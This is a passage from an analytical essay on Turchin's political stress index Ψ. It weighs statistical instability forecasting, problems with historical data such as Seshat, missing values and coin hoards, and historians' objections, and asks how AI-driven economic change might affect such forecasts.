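In December 2023, Zeng and colleagues also gave their data to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked for a forecast. Claude forecast that by 2050 China's revenue would fall from 26 to 23 per cent of GDP and its spending from 35 to 31 per cent, so the deficit would shrink slightly, from 9 to 8 per cent. Zeng and colleagues describe this forecast as overlapping with theirs, but a slightly smaller deficit is not a fiscal crisis. Agreement between two forecasts would not show that either was right, and Zeng and colleagues do not test their model on past events.

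Zeng and colleagues also question Turchin's central mechanism. They argue that educated people with high status and low incomes have long existed without causing instability. Turchin would point to lawyers such as Robespierre and Lenin as counterexamples. China cannot settle this dispute, because the number of Chinese graduates is also rising steeply and both theories therefore predict trouble there. The United States is a better test, since Turchin considers it to be in crisis while Zeng and colleagues think it can manage.

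Advanced AI could invalidate the fiscal forecast more easily than Turchin's, because Zeng and colleagues assume that a government's income depends on the size of its working-age population. If AI systems produced most of the output and governments managed to tax it, an ageing country could have a healthy budget despite a shrinking workforce.

### Statistical forecasts of instability

Political scientists have a longer record of forecasting instability with statistics. The best-known effort is the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the CIA began funding in 1994. Goldstone, a leading member, describes its main model with Bates, Epstein and colleagues in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). The task force matched countries that suffered a civil war, genocide or regime collapse with similar countries that stayed calm, and looked for differences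 between them two years before the crisis.

The model classified over 80 per cent of the cases correctly using only four variables: the type of political regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and official discrimination against minorities. Partial democracies whose politics had split into hostile factions were at especially high risk. Although Goldstone invented the original political stress index, this model does not include relative wages, the number of elites or public debt.

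A model that is 80 per cent accurate still gives many false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose that 5 out of 150 countries will have a crisis in the next two years, and that the model correctly classifies 80 per cent of those that will and 80 per cent of those that won't. It will give a warning for 4 of the 5, but also for 29 of the other 145. Only 4 of its 33 warnings, or about 12 per cent, will be right. A list of these 33 countries can help a government decide where to send diplomats, but being on it doesn't mean that a country will probably have a crisis.

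The model's accuracy has also declined. Bowlsby, Chenoweth, Hendrix and Moyer (2020), in *The Future Is a Moving Target*, applied it to later years and found that it had performed best from 1995 to 2004, the period Goldstone and his colleagues had used to validate it, and considerably worse afterwards. The Arab uprisings were only part of the reason. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, a model that fits the twentieth century could fail in an economy transformed by AI.

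Newer systems forecast more often and in more detail. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run ViEWS, which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths from political violence up to three years ahead. Much of its accuracy comes from predicting that violent places will stay violent, because recent violence in the same place is among its most useful predictors. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the outbreak of conflict in a previously peaceful country the "hard problem" of prediction. This case matters most for anyone worried about AI in rich democracies.

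The Task Force's model ranks countries by their risk over the next two years, while Ψ tracks the pressure in one country over decades. A stable, rich democracy will nearly always rank near the bottom of the Task Force's list, even if its Ψ has doubled. Still, the statistical forecasters have measured how often they are wrong, and nobody can do that for Ψ from a single completed forecast. Researchers could calculate Ψ's components for many countries, add them to a statistical model and test whether its forecasts for later years improve.

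## Auditing the historical data

Testing Ψ on many countries and periods would require figures from times when nobody counted the elite or polled the public. Researchers estimate these figures from the evidence that survives, and a gap in that evidence can be mistaken for a fact about the society. An auditor can recalculate the result with a different data series, a different coding rule or one term left out to see whether it changes.

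### How Seshat records a crisis

Much of the data on past societies comes from Seshat, a databank that Turchin, the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and others began building in 2011. It organizes data by polity, meaning any independent political unit from a village to an empire. Research assistants collect the information from published work, with advice from historians and archaeologists.

Seshat's raw data file on crises, *Crisis Consequences*, has 169 records, one more than the published study used. Each record names a polity, gives the first and last year of the crisis, and contains 21 coded entries. Fifteen are the consequences that make up the severity score, and six are reforms such as a wider right to vote. Coders mark each entry as present, absent, inferred present, inferred absent or "suspected unknown". They also write a short account with references. For the Hohokam, a farming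 culture in what is now Arizona, they cite one scholarly book, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a National Park Service web page.

The file has flags for disputed and uncertain cases, but coders left them empty in all of the first nine records. Of the 189 entries in those records, 99 are suspected unknowns. Most of these nine societies left few or no written records, so the proportion is probably lower in the rest of the file.

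Some of the unknown consequences may have happened, which would make the true score higher. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023), which uses an earlier list of 13 consequences, acknowledges that the lowest scores include both crises in which none of these happened and crises for which no surviving source mentions them. The simplest check is to calculate each score twice, once treating every unknown as absent and once treating every unknown as present.

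| Crisis | Consequences present or inferred | Unknown | Possible score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Han China, 11 BCE–9 CE | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cahokia, 1200–1250 | 2 | 5 | 2–7 |
| Classic Maya, 800–900 | 6 | 6 | 6–12 |
| Hohokam, 1350–1450 | 3 | 11 | 3–14 |

Counting unknowns as absent gives the Chinese and Hohokam crises the same score of 3, but the Hohokam crisis could have been among the worst in the dataset. Coders also seem to differ about when to mark something as unknown. Cahokia, near modern St Louis, had no writing, yet its record lists uprisings, civil war and assassination as absent, while the Hohokam record lists all three as unknown. Two people could code the same cases separately and compare their answers to find out how much this matters.

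*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) reports that the crisis researchers began with 250 cases and dropped those with too little data. This was sensible, but it skews the sample towards recent, literate societies.

Another problem is that some records don't cover a single state. Ψ describes a state with one treasury and one set of elites competing for its posts, but the Classic Maya lived in many rival cities, and the Hohokam record covers a whole culture over 1,200 years. Nobody could calculate a meaningful Ψ for either, so a test of the index would have to leave them out.

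### Deciding when a crisis starts and ends

FJehn quotes the crisis researchers' definition of a crisis as a time when signs of unrest or failing institutions "appear on the rise compared to previous generations", with the comparison going back about fifty years. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some lasted less than one year and others more than 200. The crisis in the Rosario period in Mexico's Oaxaca Valley runs from 700 to 500 BCE, the polity's entire span, so the record has no calmer period for comparison.

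Long crises are easier to predict by chance. Suppose that a polity lasts 300 years and that an index peaks in a random year. The peak will fall inside a 22-year crisis about 7 per cent of the time, and inside a 100-year crisis about 33 per cent of the time. A fair test would compare the index's success rate with these rates.

Even the same team can date a crisis differently. The Seshat file puts the break-up of the Monte Albán state, also in Oaxaca, between 900 and 1000. *Navigating polycrisis* places its decline in the ninth century and reports a falling population, whereas the coders marked population decline as absent because the valley's total population was rising. Both descriptions are reasonable, but whether an index that peaked in 850 succeeds depends on which date is used.

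Scholars of modern civil wars have similar trouble. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War* shows that small changes in coding, including the dates on which wars start and end, can alter a study's results. An explicit coding rule makes this effect easier to test. For some analyses, the Center for Systemic Peace, which compiles data on state failure, merges events separated by five years or less, and others can repeat the analysis with two years or ten. Seshat's definition leaves more to judgement, so an auditor would have to shift the dates of each crisis by a few decades and check whether they still match Ψ.

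### Missing values and moralizing gods

In 2019, Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues published a study in *Nature* about moralizing gods, who punish people for treating each other badly. According to one theory, belief in such gods helped large societies form because it allowed strangers to trust each other. The study used Seshat records from 414 societies in 30 regions (LSE, *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*). It concluded, contrary to the theory, that moralizing gods appeared only after a society had grown to about a million people.

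Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the study's computer code in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. Of the study's 801 observations on moralizing gods, 490 (61 per cent) were unknown or suspected unknown. The code converted all 490 to zero, the value for a society without such gods, and the study's article did not mention this.

Counting missing evidence as absence can exaggerate differences between societies. Suppose there are 100 small societies and 100 large ones. Evidence survives for 20 of the small societies, 16 of which had moralizing gods, and for 90 of the large ones, 81 of which had them. Among societies with evidence, the rates are 80 and 90 per cent. If a researcher counts every unknown as absent, the rates become 16 and 81 per cent, and moralizing gods appear far more common in large societies.

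Most of the real unknowns likewise came from small societies without writing. In Hawai'i, for instance, people probably believed in gods who punished wrongdoing well before Europeans came, but the data dated the belief to the arrival of Europeans, who wrote it down. Beheim and colleagues reran the analysis with three standard treatments of missing values, which were to drop the unknowns, fill them in by sampling from the known values, or treat presence and absence as equally likely. In all three versions, moralizing gods were already likely in much smaller and simpler societies than in the original analysis.

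Beheim and colleagues also tested the dates of the gods' first appearance. The original study found that social complexity had grown faster in the seven centuries before the gods appeared than in the seven centuries after. Moving the first appearance back by one century, the smallest step in the data, reversed the result.

Conquest also distorted the figures, because coders had given conquered regions the population of their conquerors. In the data, the Deccan in India went from a few thousand people to around 20 million within a century. When Beheim and colleagues left out the six regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the gods, the difference between the two periods was no longer statistically significant.

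The reanalysis is strong evidence against the original claim but weaker evidence that moralizing gods came first. In the 12 regions the study tested over time, the data contain only one known absence of moralizing gods before their first appearance. Dropping the unknown values therefore leaves very little information about societies that lacked such gods. Six of the 15 critics also worked on a rival database of religious history, though this does not affect the arithmetic.

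Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the article and published a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*. They enlarged the database, changed how they analysed missing values, and reported that their main findings had not changed significantly. They may be right, but an auditor would want to know how many unknown values they had since replaced with definite ones, and on what evidence. They also deserve some credit for the correction, because Beheim and colleagues could find the error only after the original team had published its data and code.

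A researcher testing Ψ could easily make the same mistake by treating a century with no recorded revolt as peaceful. Revolts would then seem to begin when literate observers arrived. Growing states tend to have better records, larger cities and more officials, so Ψ, which includes cities and elites, might appear to predict revolts when it was only correlated with the spread of writing. Repeating the test with the three treatments that Beheim and colleagues used would reveal this.

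### Elite numbers and early wages

Turchin usually calculates the size of the elite from wages instead of counting its members, so a constant error in the wage data produces a false trend in the elite's calculated size. Suppose the true relative wage always equals w0, the level at which the elite stays the same size, but the wage series is 5 per cent too low. With w0 = 1 and μ0 = 0.002, the calculated elite grows from 2 per cent of the population to about 2.5 per cent in fifty years. Because the formula squares the elite's share, calculated elite mobilization potential (EMP) rises by roughly 60 per cent, although nothing in the society has changed. If the researcher estimated w0 from the same faulty series, much of the error would cancel out.

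The best check is to replace the calculated elite with a count from tax rolls, lists of officials or university registers. Where no such records exist, a second check is to calculate Ψ without EMP. If Ψ still rises and falls at the same times, its match with past crises is not evidence for elite overproduction. A third check is to feed randomly generated wages into the equations. If Ψ still often rises before the crisis, the equations are producing the match.

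Archaeologists sometimes have only buildings as evidence. At Monte Albán, the homes of the elite grew larger relative to the median house after about 800, and Hoyer and colleagues interpret this as fiercer competition among elites. But larger houses also suggest richer elites, and in Turchin's formula a rise in elite income lowers EMP. The same houses could therefore raise or lower the index, depending on which term the researcher uses them to estimate.

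Estimates of wages and GDP from before modern statistics are also uncertain. Early wage series often rely on the daily pay of builders and labourers in a few towns, because churches, colleges and city governments recorded what they paid them. A building boom in one city could therefore look like better living standards for a whole country. These records also rarely show how many days a year people worked, or what a farming family earned. Historians have to reconstruct GDP as well, and some methods use wages, so the same error can affect both the wage and the GDP figure used to calculate the relative wage.

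Turchin has been looking for evidence of well-being that does not depend on pay. *Two Millennia of European History Written on Bones* (Turchin, 2026) uses more than 15,000 skeletons from over a hundred European sites. Poor diet and disease in childhood can stunt growth and mark the bones, so skeletons provide a check on wage series. However, archaeologists can often date a cemetery only to within a century or so, and crowded towns could make people less healthy even while their pay was rising. If skeletal health and wages both decline before a crisis, that is much stronger evidence of falling living standards than a decline in either alone.

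### Trust polls and newspaper counts

The American series on trust in government begins in 1958, so nobody can calculate the full modern index for the Civil War or for the violence around 1920. Researchers also cannot tell whether trust in 1958 was normal or unusually high. This affects the result because distrust multiplies the other terms in Ψ, so a rise in distrust from 25 to 80 per cent, for example, would more than triple Ψ by itself. A researcher can leave distrust out and see how much of the recent rise in Ψ remains.

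Poll respondents who trust the government "some of the time" count as distrustful but may be healthy sceptics. Recalculating the index with only the "never" answers would be another useful check.

Counts of riots and protests have a different weakness, because they depend on what journalists choose to report. *Protest Dynamics in the Global Context* lists bias, low coverage and the high cost of updating among the known problems of databases compiled by hand from traditional media. Media interest in crises also changes over time. Researchers who studied 235 years of *The Times* of London found that coverage of crises had grown while the number of crises had not, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Increase in media coverage of crises but not in the number of crises* (2024).

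Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge various biases in their event counts, so they compared the counts with a second database. But both databases draw on *The New York Times*, so if its editors neglected riots in small towns, both counts would tend to be too low. Independent sources, such as police and hospital records or local newspapers, would provide a better comparison. Reporters are also less likely to overlook deaths than marches.

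Changes in reporting probably do not explain the whole tenfold rise in American unrest after 2010. For them to explain all of it, the share of events that journalists noticed would have had to rise tenfold too, for example from 8 per cent to 80 per cent. That is hard to believe for riots in a country with so many reporters, though phone cameras and social media may have made small demonstrations much easier to find. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than its size.

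For earlier centuries, Turchin's team has tried using language models to list uprisings, coups and separatist rebellions. Reddish (2026) explains in *The Feverish Library* that the aim was to identify periods of crisis systematically. Her subtitle, "Or, how (not) to do history with LLMs", suggests that the results were unreliable, as do the titles of posts by two of her colleagues that Turchin's newsletter also published, "Persuasively Wrong" and "Unravelling Hallucinations". Even a model that invented nothing could reproduce the emphasis of the books it was trained on, and so find the most unrest in periods that historians already consider turbulent. Researchers would need to trace each event to a source and have someone who did not know the value of Ψ check it.

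### Coin hoards

Buried coin hoards provide a measure of instability that does not rely on chroniclers. *Work on Political Instability*, another page on Turchin's website, lists an April 2026 post in which he presents them as a quantitative proxy for instability. Years earlier, he explained on the radio programme Science Update that people hide their money in dangerous times and dig it up again if the danger passes. If they die or flee, the coins stay in the ground, so many unrecovered hoards from one period suggest that many owners came to harm.

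The number of hoards that archaeologists know about is

hoards buried × share never recovered × share found and reported

Suppose people bury 1,000 hoards in a peaceful decade and fail to recover 5 per cent of them, which leaves 50 in the ground. In a decade of war they bury 1,500 and fail to recover 20 per cent, which leaves 300. The number of unrecovered hoards is then a sensitive measure of violence, because it rises sixfold when burials rise by only half. But the number found today could also differ sixfold between two equally peaceful regions if modern treasure hunters had searched one six times as thoroughly.

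Scholars have long connected coin hoards with war. The older article *Coin Hoards and the Pattern of Violence in the Late Republic* noted how widely the number of hoards varies between periods of Roman history. In *Coin hoards speak of population declines in Ancient Rome*, Turchin and the historian Walter Scheidel used hoards to address a dispute about the Roman census. The citizen population of Italy more than doubled in the first century BCE if the early emperors' censuses counted only men, but it fell if they also counted women and children.

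Turchin and Scheidel fitted a simple model of coin hoards and population to the period before 100 BCE, then used it to predict a population decline over the following century. Separating the two periods was good practice, but no independent count exists to confirm the decline, and the model assumes that instability affected population in the same way in both periods.

*Coin hoards of the Roman Empire*, a paper on a large collection of these finds, supports the basic idea, since peaks in hoarding coincide with periods of insecurity. It also discusses biases in how people buried hoards, failed to recover them, and found and reported them. Hoards from the centre, south and east of the empire are clearly under-represented. This could be because the core provinces were safer and most soldiers served on the frontiers, or because people search for and report hoards more often in some modern countries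 than in others.

Not everyone who buried coins intended to come back for them, according to *Why Did They Not Recover the Hoards?* (2026). The Debrief's article on the study lists tax avoidance and natural disasters as other possible explanations. Foreign invasion is a more serious problem for structural-demographic theory, which mainly concerns conflict within a society. A frontier province that barbarians raided every summer might have many hoards and a low Ψ. Someone testing the theory should therefore repeat the analysis without the frontier provinces, and compare the peaks in hoarding with civil wars that written sources date independently.

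Archaeologists usually date a hoard by its newest coin. If the mint produced few coins for twenty years, a hoard buried at the end of those years could look twenty years older than it is. The unrest would then seem to come before the pressures supposed to cause it, or an index that rose shortly before the unrest could appear to give no warning. Grouping hoards into longer periods reduces this error but makes the test of timing less precise.

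Turchin writes that researchers should ideally have several proxies for instability and for each of the three pressures behind it. That would address most of these problems, provided that researchers choose the proxies before they see which ones fit. Four candidates for each of the four variables give 256 possible combinations, and a few would probably match the past by luck.

### Modern data and old relationships

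An analyst studying AI in 2030 will have much better data than a historian of Rome. Governments publish figures on wages, public debt and the age of the population, and pollsters regularly ask about trust. The size of the elite will still be hard to measure, but tax records and professional registers allow a real count.

However, more accurate inputs cannot show how strongly a society will react when those inputs change. Suppose AI lowers the relative wage by 20 per cent, and the estimate of the new wage is accurate to within 2 per cent. In Turchin's formula, mass mobilization potential (MMP) then rises by between 23 and 28 per cent. If the analyst instead cubes MMP, as Ortmans and colleagues did to fit British unrest, its contribution to Ψ nearly doubles. The choice of formula therefore affects the result far more than measuring the wage more precisely would, and that choice depends on evidence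 from earlier crises.

Turchin and Hoyer say the theory has predicted or retrodicted instability in about twenty past societies. They plan to refine it by learning from its errors, but for many of those societies, the figures for wages and elites and the dates of unrest are themselves estimates. All of these societies also depended on human workers and soldiers, so even perfect records could not show how people's anger would affect a government that no longer needed them.

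## Weighing the historians' objections

Most of the historians who reject structural-demographic theory doubt that any formula can explain a revolution, so better data would not satisfy them. In a 1993 exchange with Goldstone in The New York Review of Books, Lawrence Stone, a historian of England, conceded that the general argument was "not an unreasonable one". But he called Goldstone's index "pseudo-scientific" and complained that Goldstone had not explained how he weighted its components.

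Someone studying AI could take Stone's advice, give up forecasting with Ψ, and still use the theory as a checklist of things to examine, such as pay, blocked careers, public debt and trust in government. Some objections count against both uses, and others only against forecasting.

### Contingency and individual choice

In *Fireside Friday* (2021), the ancient historian Bret Devereaux argues that people are not interchangeable enough for this kind of model. A physicist cannot follow one molecule of gas but can predict how the whole gas behaves, because the differences between molecules cancel out. Turchin, who used to model populations of Mexican bean beetles, needs the differences between people to cancel out in a similar way.

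Devereaux's counterexample is Chinggis Khan. When he was born, the technology of steppe warfare was at least two thousand years old, China had already been divided several times, and the Mongol institutions he used or broke up had existed for centuries. Yet nobody had united the whole steppe. His closest rival, Jamukha, was too attached to the old clan hierarchy to promote men on merit, so he could not simply have taken Chinggis's place. Devereaux thinks the Black Death later moved west along the roads that the Mongol conquests opened. If so, one man's career helped bring the plague to Western Europe, where it made labour scarce and disturbed the cycles that Turchin studies.

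Goldstone had already answered a similar argument from some historians, who blamed the English Civil War on the incompetence of Charles I and on quarrels within the elite. He replied that by the 1630s the country was under so much pressure that any Parliament was likely to produce sharp conflict, whoever was king. He could also point to the waves of revolution across many countries. Turchin's picture of a narrow valley that opens out at the bottom leaves more room for individuals, whose choices could decide how a crisis ends even if they could not have prevented it. Bailey Stone's *The Anatomy of Revolution Revisited* takes a middle position on England, France and Russia, keeping the long-term pressures but giving more weight to what people chose to do.

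The Mongol example is less damaging to Ψ than it looks, because most of the countries that Chinggis Khan changed were victims of an invasion, which the index is not meant to forecast. The example does more harm to the search for "general laws" of history, which Turchin and Nefedov announced in their 2009 book *Secular Cycles*. Devereaux's Roman examples are harder to set aside. Marius, Sulla, Pompey, Caesar and Octavian all reached a position from which they could dominate the Republic by force, and their different personalities mattered greatly. An index might have shown that the Republic was in danger, but it would not have predicted what each of these men would do with his army.

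Contingency matters more when a few people make the decisions. If 10,000 factory owners decide independently whether to make concessions to their workers, and each is equally likely to agree or refuse, there is about a 95 per cent chance that between 49 and 51 per cent will agree. If five heads of AI companies make the decision instead, there is a 3 in 8 chance that at least four will choose the same way, and nobody can predict which way. A forecast of an AI-aided coup would therefore be especially unreliable. Gradual disempowerment is easier to model because it would result from choices by millions of firms, customers and officials. A checklist can cover both if it names the people who control the most powerful systems and lists what each of them could do alone.

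### What counts as an elite or a state

Christian Parenti's review of *End Times* in Compact accuses Turchin of leaving his central concept, the elite, vague. Turchin first treats American elites as the richest tenth of the population, then includes anyone with power through force, wealth, office or persuasion. The second definition might also cover academics and online influencers. Parenti also thinks Turchin's comparison of elite competition to musical chairs fits only some careers. Congress has a fixed number of seats, but the number of technology companies and lobbying jobs can grow.

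Vague categories let the same fact support opposite conclusions. In 2020, 36 candidates for office spent at least $1 million of their own money on their campaigns, compared with one in all of the 1990s. Turchin sees this as a sign that too many rich people are competing for power. Parenti suggests that the rich may have more options than before, since they no longer need to raise money or please party bosses. Turchin's reading would be more convincing with evidence that the losers turned against the political system.

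Christophe Darmangeat, a French writer on anthropology, makes a similar complaint about a different book, Turchin's account of how large societies evolved. Darmangeat (2026), in *Ultrasociety (Peter Turchin)*, welcomes a scholar who still asks large questions, but says that Turchin works very crudely and neglects details and, worse, definitions. He allows that the book's popular style may exaggerate the fault. Mounk doubts that an idea suited to developing countries, such as South Korea after the war, also explains instability in the richest ones.

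"State" is no easier to define. Parenti thinks the greatest weakness of *End Times* is that it has no theory of the state, although the American government now has means of control that it lacked even in 1980. He exaggerates when he calls the politics of the 2020s a new totalitarianism. But he is right that debt and distrust alone cannot show how a modern government differs from the English Crown in 1640, which had no police databases or constant phone surveillance.

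Defenders of the index can reply that it compares a country only with its own past, so a definition needs to stay constant only within that country. Goldstone adds that the same pressures should produce different results under different institutions. This is a reasonable defence of calculating Ψ for the United States, but it does not help researchers learn what usually follows a high Ψ. One country has too few crises to establish that, so researchers would also need cases from societies with different elites and states.

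AI weakens even the first part of the defence, because it could change what the categories mean within one country in ten years. A government might have 1,000 senior officials in both 2025 and 2035, but by 2035 they might mostly approve decisions that AI systems have drafted. The number of posts per person would be the same, but the posts would carry far less power, and the count might leave out the people who configure the systems. An analyst with a checklist can ask directly who can make or block a decision, while someone calculating Ψ has to choose a definition first and keep to it.

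### Relying on other historians' work

Researchers who compare many societies rely on what specialists have published, and someone who reads only part of a literature may adopt its mistakes. Goldstone could read only English and French when he began, although he could follow the tables in German and Spanish books. Devereaux wants newcomers to do traditional historical research before they announce a revolution in the field. He complains that they present old ideas as discoveries, including cycles of political decline, which the Greek historian Polybius described in the second century BCE. Historians may have tested and rejected such ideas long ago.

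A modeller's choice of literature can also determine the explanation in advance. Parenti says that Turchin largely ignores political economists' work on why the relatively equal American society of the post-war decades came to an end. In their account, workers lost because their opponents defeated them politically. German and Japanese competition cut American profits from the mid-1960s, and unions resisted when employers tried to recover the money from wages. The Federal Reserve then raised its main interest rate from around 9 per cent in 1979 to 20 per cent in 1980–81, causing mass unemployment, while governments cut taxes on the rich and deregulated industry.

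Turchin's wage model includes demand for labour and the minimum wage, so it is less simplistic than this criticism implies. But the two accounts lead to different forecasts. If a surplus of workers held wages down, wages should rise again as the workforce shrinks, whereas if political defeat held them down, they could stay low even when workers became scarce.

Specialists can also be wrong, as Goldstone found when he compared England with the Ottoman Empire. A historian of England who reviewed the article took offence at the idea that Istanbul could rival London, and Goldstone had to send the editors evidence that Istanbul had about twice London's population in 1600. He also spent years consulting experts on Turkey and China. Turchin likens his field's relationship with history to that of ecology with natural history, in which people who look for general principles need those who know particular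 cases well. He is also familiar with older theories of cycles. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a new universal history?*, notes that the fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Khaldun has been prominent in Turchin's thinking.

Using secondary works is not a fault in itself, but a result that depends on one school of historians is fragile. A fair check would be to repeat the analysis with figures from a reputable scholar who disagrees with that school.

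The objection that ancient sources are poor applies less to AI. Estimates of the population of Roman Italy range from around 5 million to three or four times that, and historians have a figure for the size of the richest census class in only one year, 225 BCE. In *On testing theories in history*, Turchin replies to Devereaux that his main test was the United States since 1789. That answers the objection for America, but he has also made claims about Rome. Someone modeling the 2030s will not need Roman census figures, but will still have to choose among experts who disagree. A model built on the 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate for legal work could also be out of date sooner than one built on an old history of France.

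### Ideology and organization

When Goldstone first proposed to study population and revolution, his adviser Theda Skocpol, a leading theorist of revolutions, warned him that people are "not just passive animals" who rebel under pressure. She thought peasants always had plenty of grievances but only sometimes had the opportunity to act on them, for instance when landlords lived elsewhere and the state was in conflict with its own elites. Historians of France such as François Furet and Keith Baker put ideas first. They thought the revolution of 1789 required a radical change in political culture, and they saw talk of population as a return to Marx or Malthus.

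Their objection has some force, because similar pressures have produced different revolts. Population grew before both the English and the French revolutions, but the peasants of the two countries behaved very differently. The American Civil War is another example. Parenti argues that many Northern workers and farmers hated slavery out of self-interest, because they feared that its expansion would take western land and give slaveholders more Senate votes, and some even feared being enslaved themselves. This popular ideology helped elect Lincoln. Turchin concentrates on Northern elites, and his model of the period leaves slavery out.

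Goldstone considers ideas, but he tends to treat them as a response to pressure. In his exchange with Stone, he wrote that population growth had caused such upheaval in English society that many people turned to Puritanism for discipline and answers. His *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* has a chapter on ideology, which comes after the chapters on how states broke down and covers the struggles and rebuilding that followed. In his 2017 retrospective, he does not concede that he gave ideology too little weight.

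Hardship did not determine which ideas people adopted, and that choice can determine whom they fight. An index that measures hardship but leaves out radical ideas may therefore fail to show who the opposing sides will be. At most, Goldstone's reply justifies using Ψ to judge how likely a conflict is.

The theory also depends on frustrated people becoming leaders, and Parenti gives two prominent exceptions. Fidel Castro was a planter's son with a promising legal career, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson inherited money and became very successful. Turchin presents both as counter-elites, yet neither man had failed to get into the elite. Neither these two exceptions nor a list of lawyers who led revolutions can settle a claim about large numbers of people. A proper test would compare the revolutionary lawyers with lawyers who stayed loyal. If 60 per cent of each group had suffered a blocked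 career, blocked careers would not explain why some lawyers became revolutionaries.

Even graduates who have lost out may not side with the workers. Parenti draws on the writer Barbara Ehrenreich, who found that insecure American professionals had become more resentful of the poor and closer to the rich in their tastes and politics. Underemployed graduates played a major part in Egypt's 2011 protests against President Mubarak, as Turchin says, but they were allied with a far larger number of religious Muslims from the countryside. They may therefore have joined a popular movement rather than created it.

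This objection is stronger for AI. Displaced lawyers and warehouse workers might blame the AI companies, immigrants or each other, and Ψ would be the same in all three cases. If AI systems wrote much of what people read about politics, their owners could influence which explanation spread. The checklist is easier to fix than the index, because an analyst can add questions about whether the people who have lost out share an explanation of what happened to them, have an organization they trust, and are willing to act together.

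### Finding places for surplus graduates

Steven Mintz, an American historian, thinks the number of ambitious graduates matters less than what a society does with them. In *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities* (2026), he points out that societies have usually had a surplus of educated people. The decades after the Second World War were the exception, because universities, newspapers and museums were expanding fast enough to employ the graduates.

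His best example is late imperial China, where the civil service examinations produced far more scholars than there were government posts. Even the lower degrees brought gentry status, and many unsuccessful candidates made a living as tutors, clerks or secretaries, so the system could tolerate a large surplus for a long time. But a society that finds places for most of its disappointed candidates can still suffer terribly because of one. Hong Xiuquan, who failed the examinations repeatedly, went on to lead the Taiping Rebellion, in which an estimated twenty million people died.

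Turchin could reply that elite overproduction already depends on the number of positions as well as the number of candidates, and Goldstone could reply that his account of Britain now allows for emigration. But the formula for Ψ still leaves out the less prestigious work, such as tutoring, that keeps many people out of politics.

That omission becomes serious with AI. Suppose that 100,000 graduates compete for 20,000 elite posts, and that 70,000 find other work they are willing to accept, which leaves 10,000 with neither. If AI then eliminates half of those other jobs, 45,000 graduates have neither. The frustrated group is four and a half times as large, although the numbers of graduates and elite posts are the same. AI could plausibly do this, because language models can tutor, draft letters and keep records.

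A job may also fail to satisfy the person who holds it. Parenti notes that 24 per cent of American doctors were salaried employees in 1983, and that by 2010 hospitals directly employed more than half. These doctors had work, but less independence than the previous generation.

French writers have been arguing over the same problem in the autumn of 2026, often using the word *déclassement*, which means ending up in a lower position than one's education seemed to promise. In *Le chaos qui vient*, published in his newsletter La voie de l'épée (2026), Michel Goya praised *End Times* enthusiastically and compared its appeal to that of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a mathematician predicts the fall of an empire. Devereaux makes the same comparison as a criticism, because such a science works in a novel only when the novelist decides that it does.

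Dagnaud (2026), in *Jeunesse*, gives figures that help to judge the objections sociologists raised in Le Monde. Half of French people aged 25 to 34 have a degree or another higher qualification, and a quarter have completed five years of higher education. In 2023, nine out of ten of that second group had jobs six years after finishing their studies. Dagnaud accepts that graduates have reason to feel poorly rewarded, but questions whether this is the main cause of their attraction to the far left.

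Her employment figure rules out a mass of jobless French graduates with advanced degrees, but not *déclassement*, because a person with a master's degree who works in a call centre also counts as employed. It would help to compare the politics of graduates whose jobs match their training with the politics of those whose jobs do not. AI will make a better test possible, since it is likely to affect some professions years before others. If displaced translators became no more radical than nurses with similar earlier views, Turchin's warning about lawyers would look much weaker.

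### Forecasting a crisis and preventing one

Devereaux suspects Turchin and his supporters of making bold claims and then retreating to modest ones when challenged. Turchin has written that "prediction is overrated", yet he used the words "almost guaranteed" when discussing the future with The Atlantic. Using the theory as a checklist might look like another such retreat.

The economist Timur Kuran gives a good reason to prefer modest claims, however. He argues that people who oppose a government hide their views until it looks weak, so nobody can know in advance how many would join a revolt. Goldstone replies that researchers can still observe debt, wages, corruption and social mobility, which shape those hidden views and therefore the risk of a revolt. AI surveillance would give people a stronger reason to hide what they think, even from pollsters.

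Goldstone compares a society under stress to someone wandering near the edge of a cliff. Nobody can predict when the person will fall, but moving away from the edge is still sensible. When Ψ is about two standard deviations above its long-term average, he recommends shifting income towards ordinary workers, repairing public finances, investing in infrastructure and, where a few firms dominate, enforcing competition law to create more senior positions.

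This use of the theory avoids the problem of dates but requires more certainty about causes. An indicator can help predict crises without causing them, but changing it can prevent a crisis only if it is one of the causes. If high debt merely accompanied past crises, paying it off would lower Ψ without preventing a crisis. Historians' objections about ideology and political conflict therefore matter to the checklist too, because they concern what causes revolutions.

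Goldstone's remedies would also affect people's power differently. Breaking up a dominant AI company would create more senior positions and make it harder for one group to control the technology. Cash payments could reduce hardship just as quickly, but would leave people dependent on the government.

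## Measuring the inputs and running an AI scenario

Ψ compares a country with its own past, so extending it into the 2030s requires both current values for its inputs and assumptions about how AI will change them. In the United States in late 2026, relative wages were slipping, recent graduates were struggling, and public debt and distrust were high. Economists could confidently attribute little of this to AI.

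### Pay and jobs

American unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, but partly because people had stopped looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs, but employers cut 6,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). One economist still called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one. Turchin would be more cautious, since he noted in 2013 that the official figures leave out people who have given up looking and so probably understate the supply of labour.

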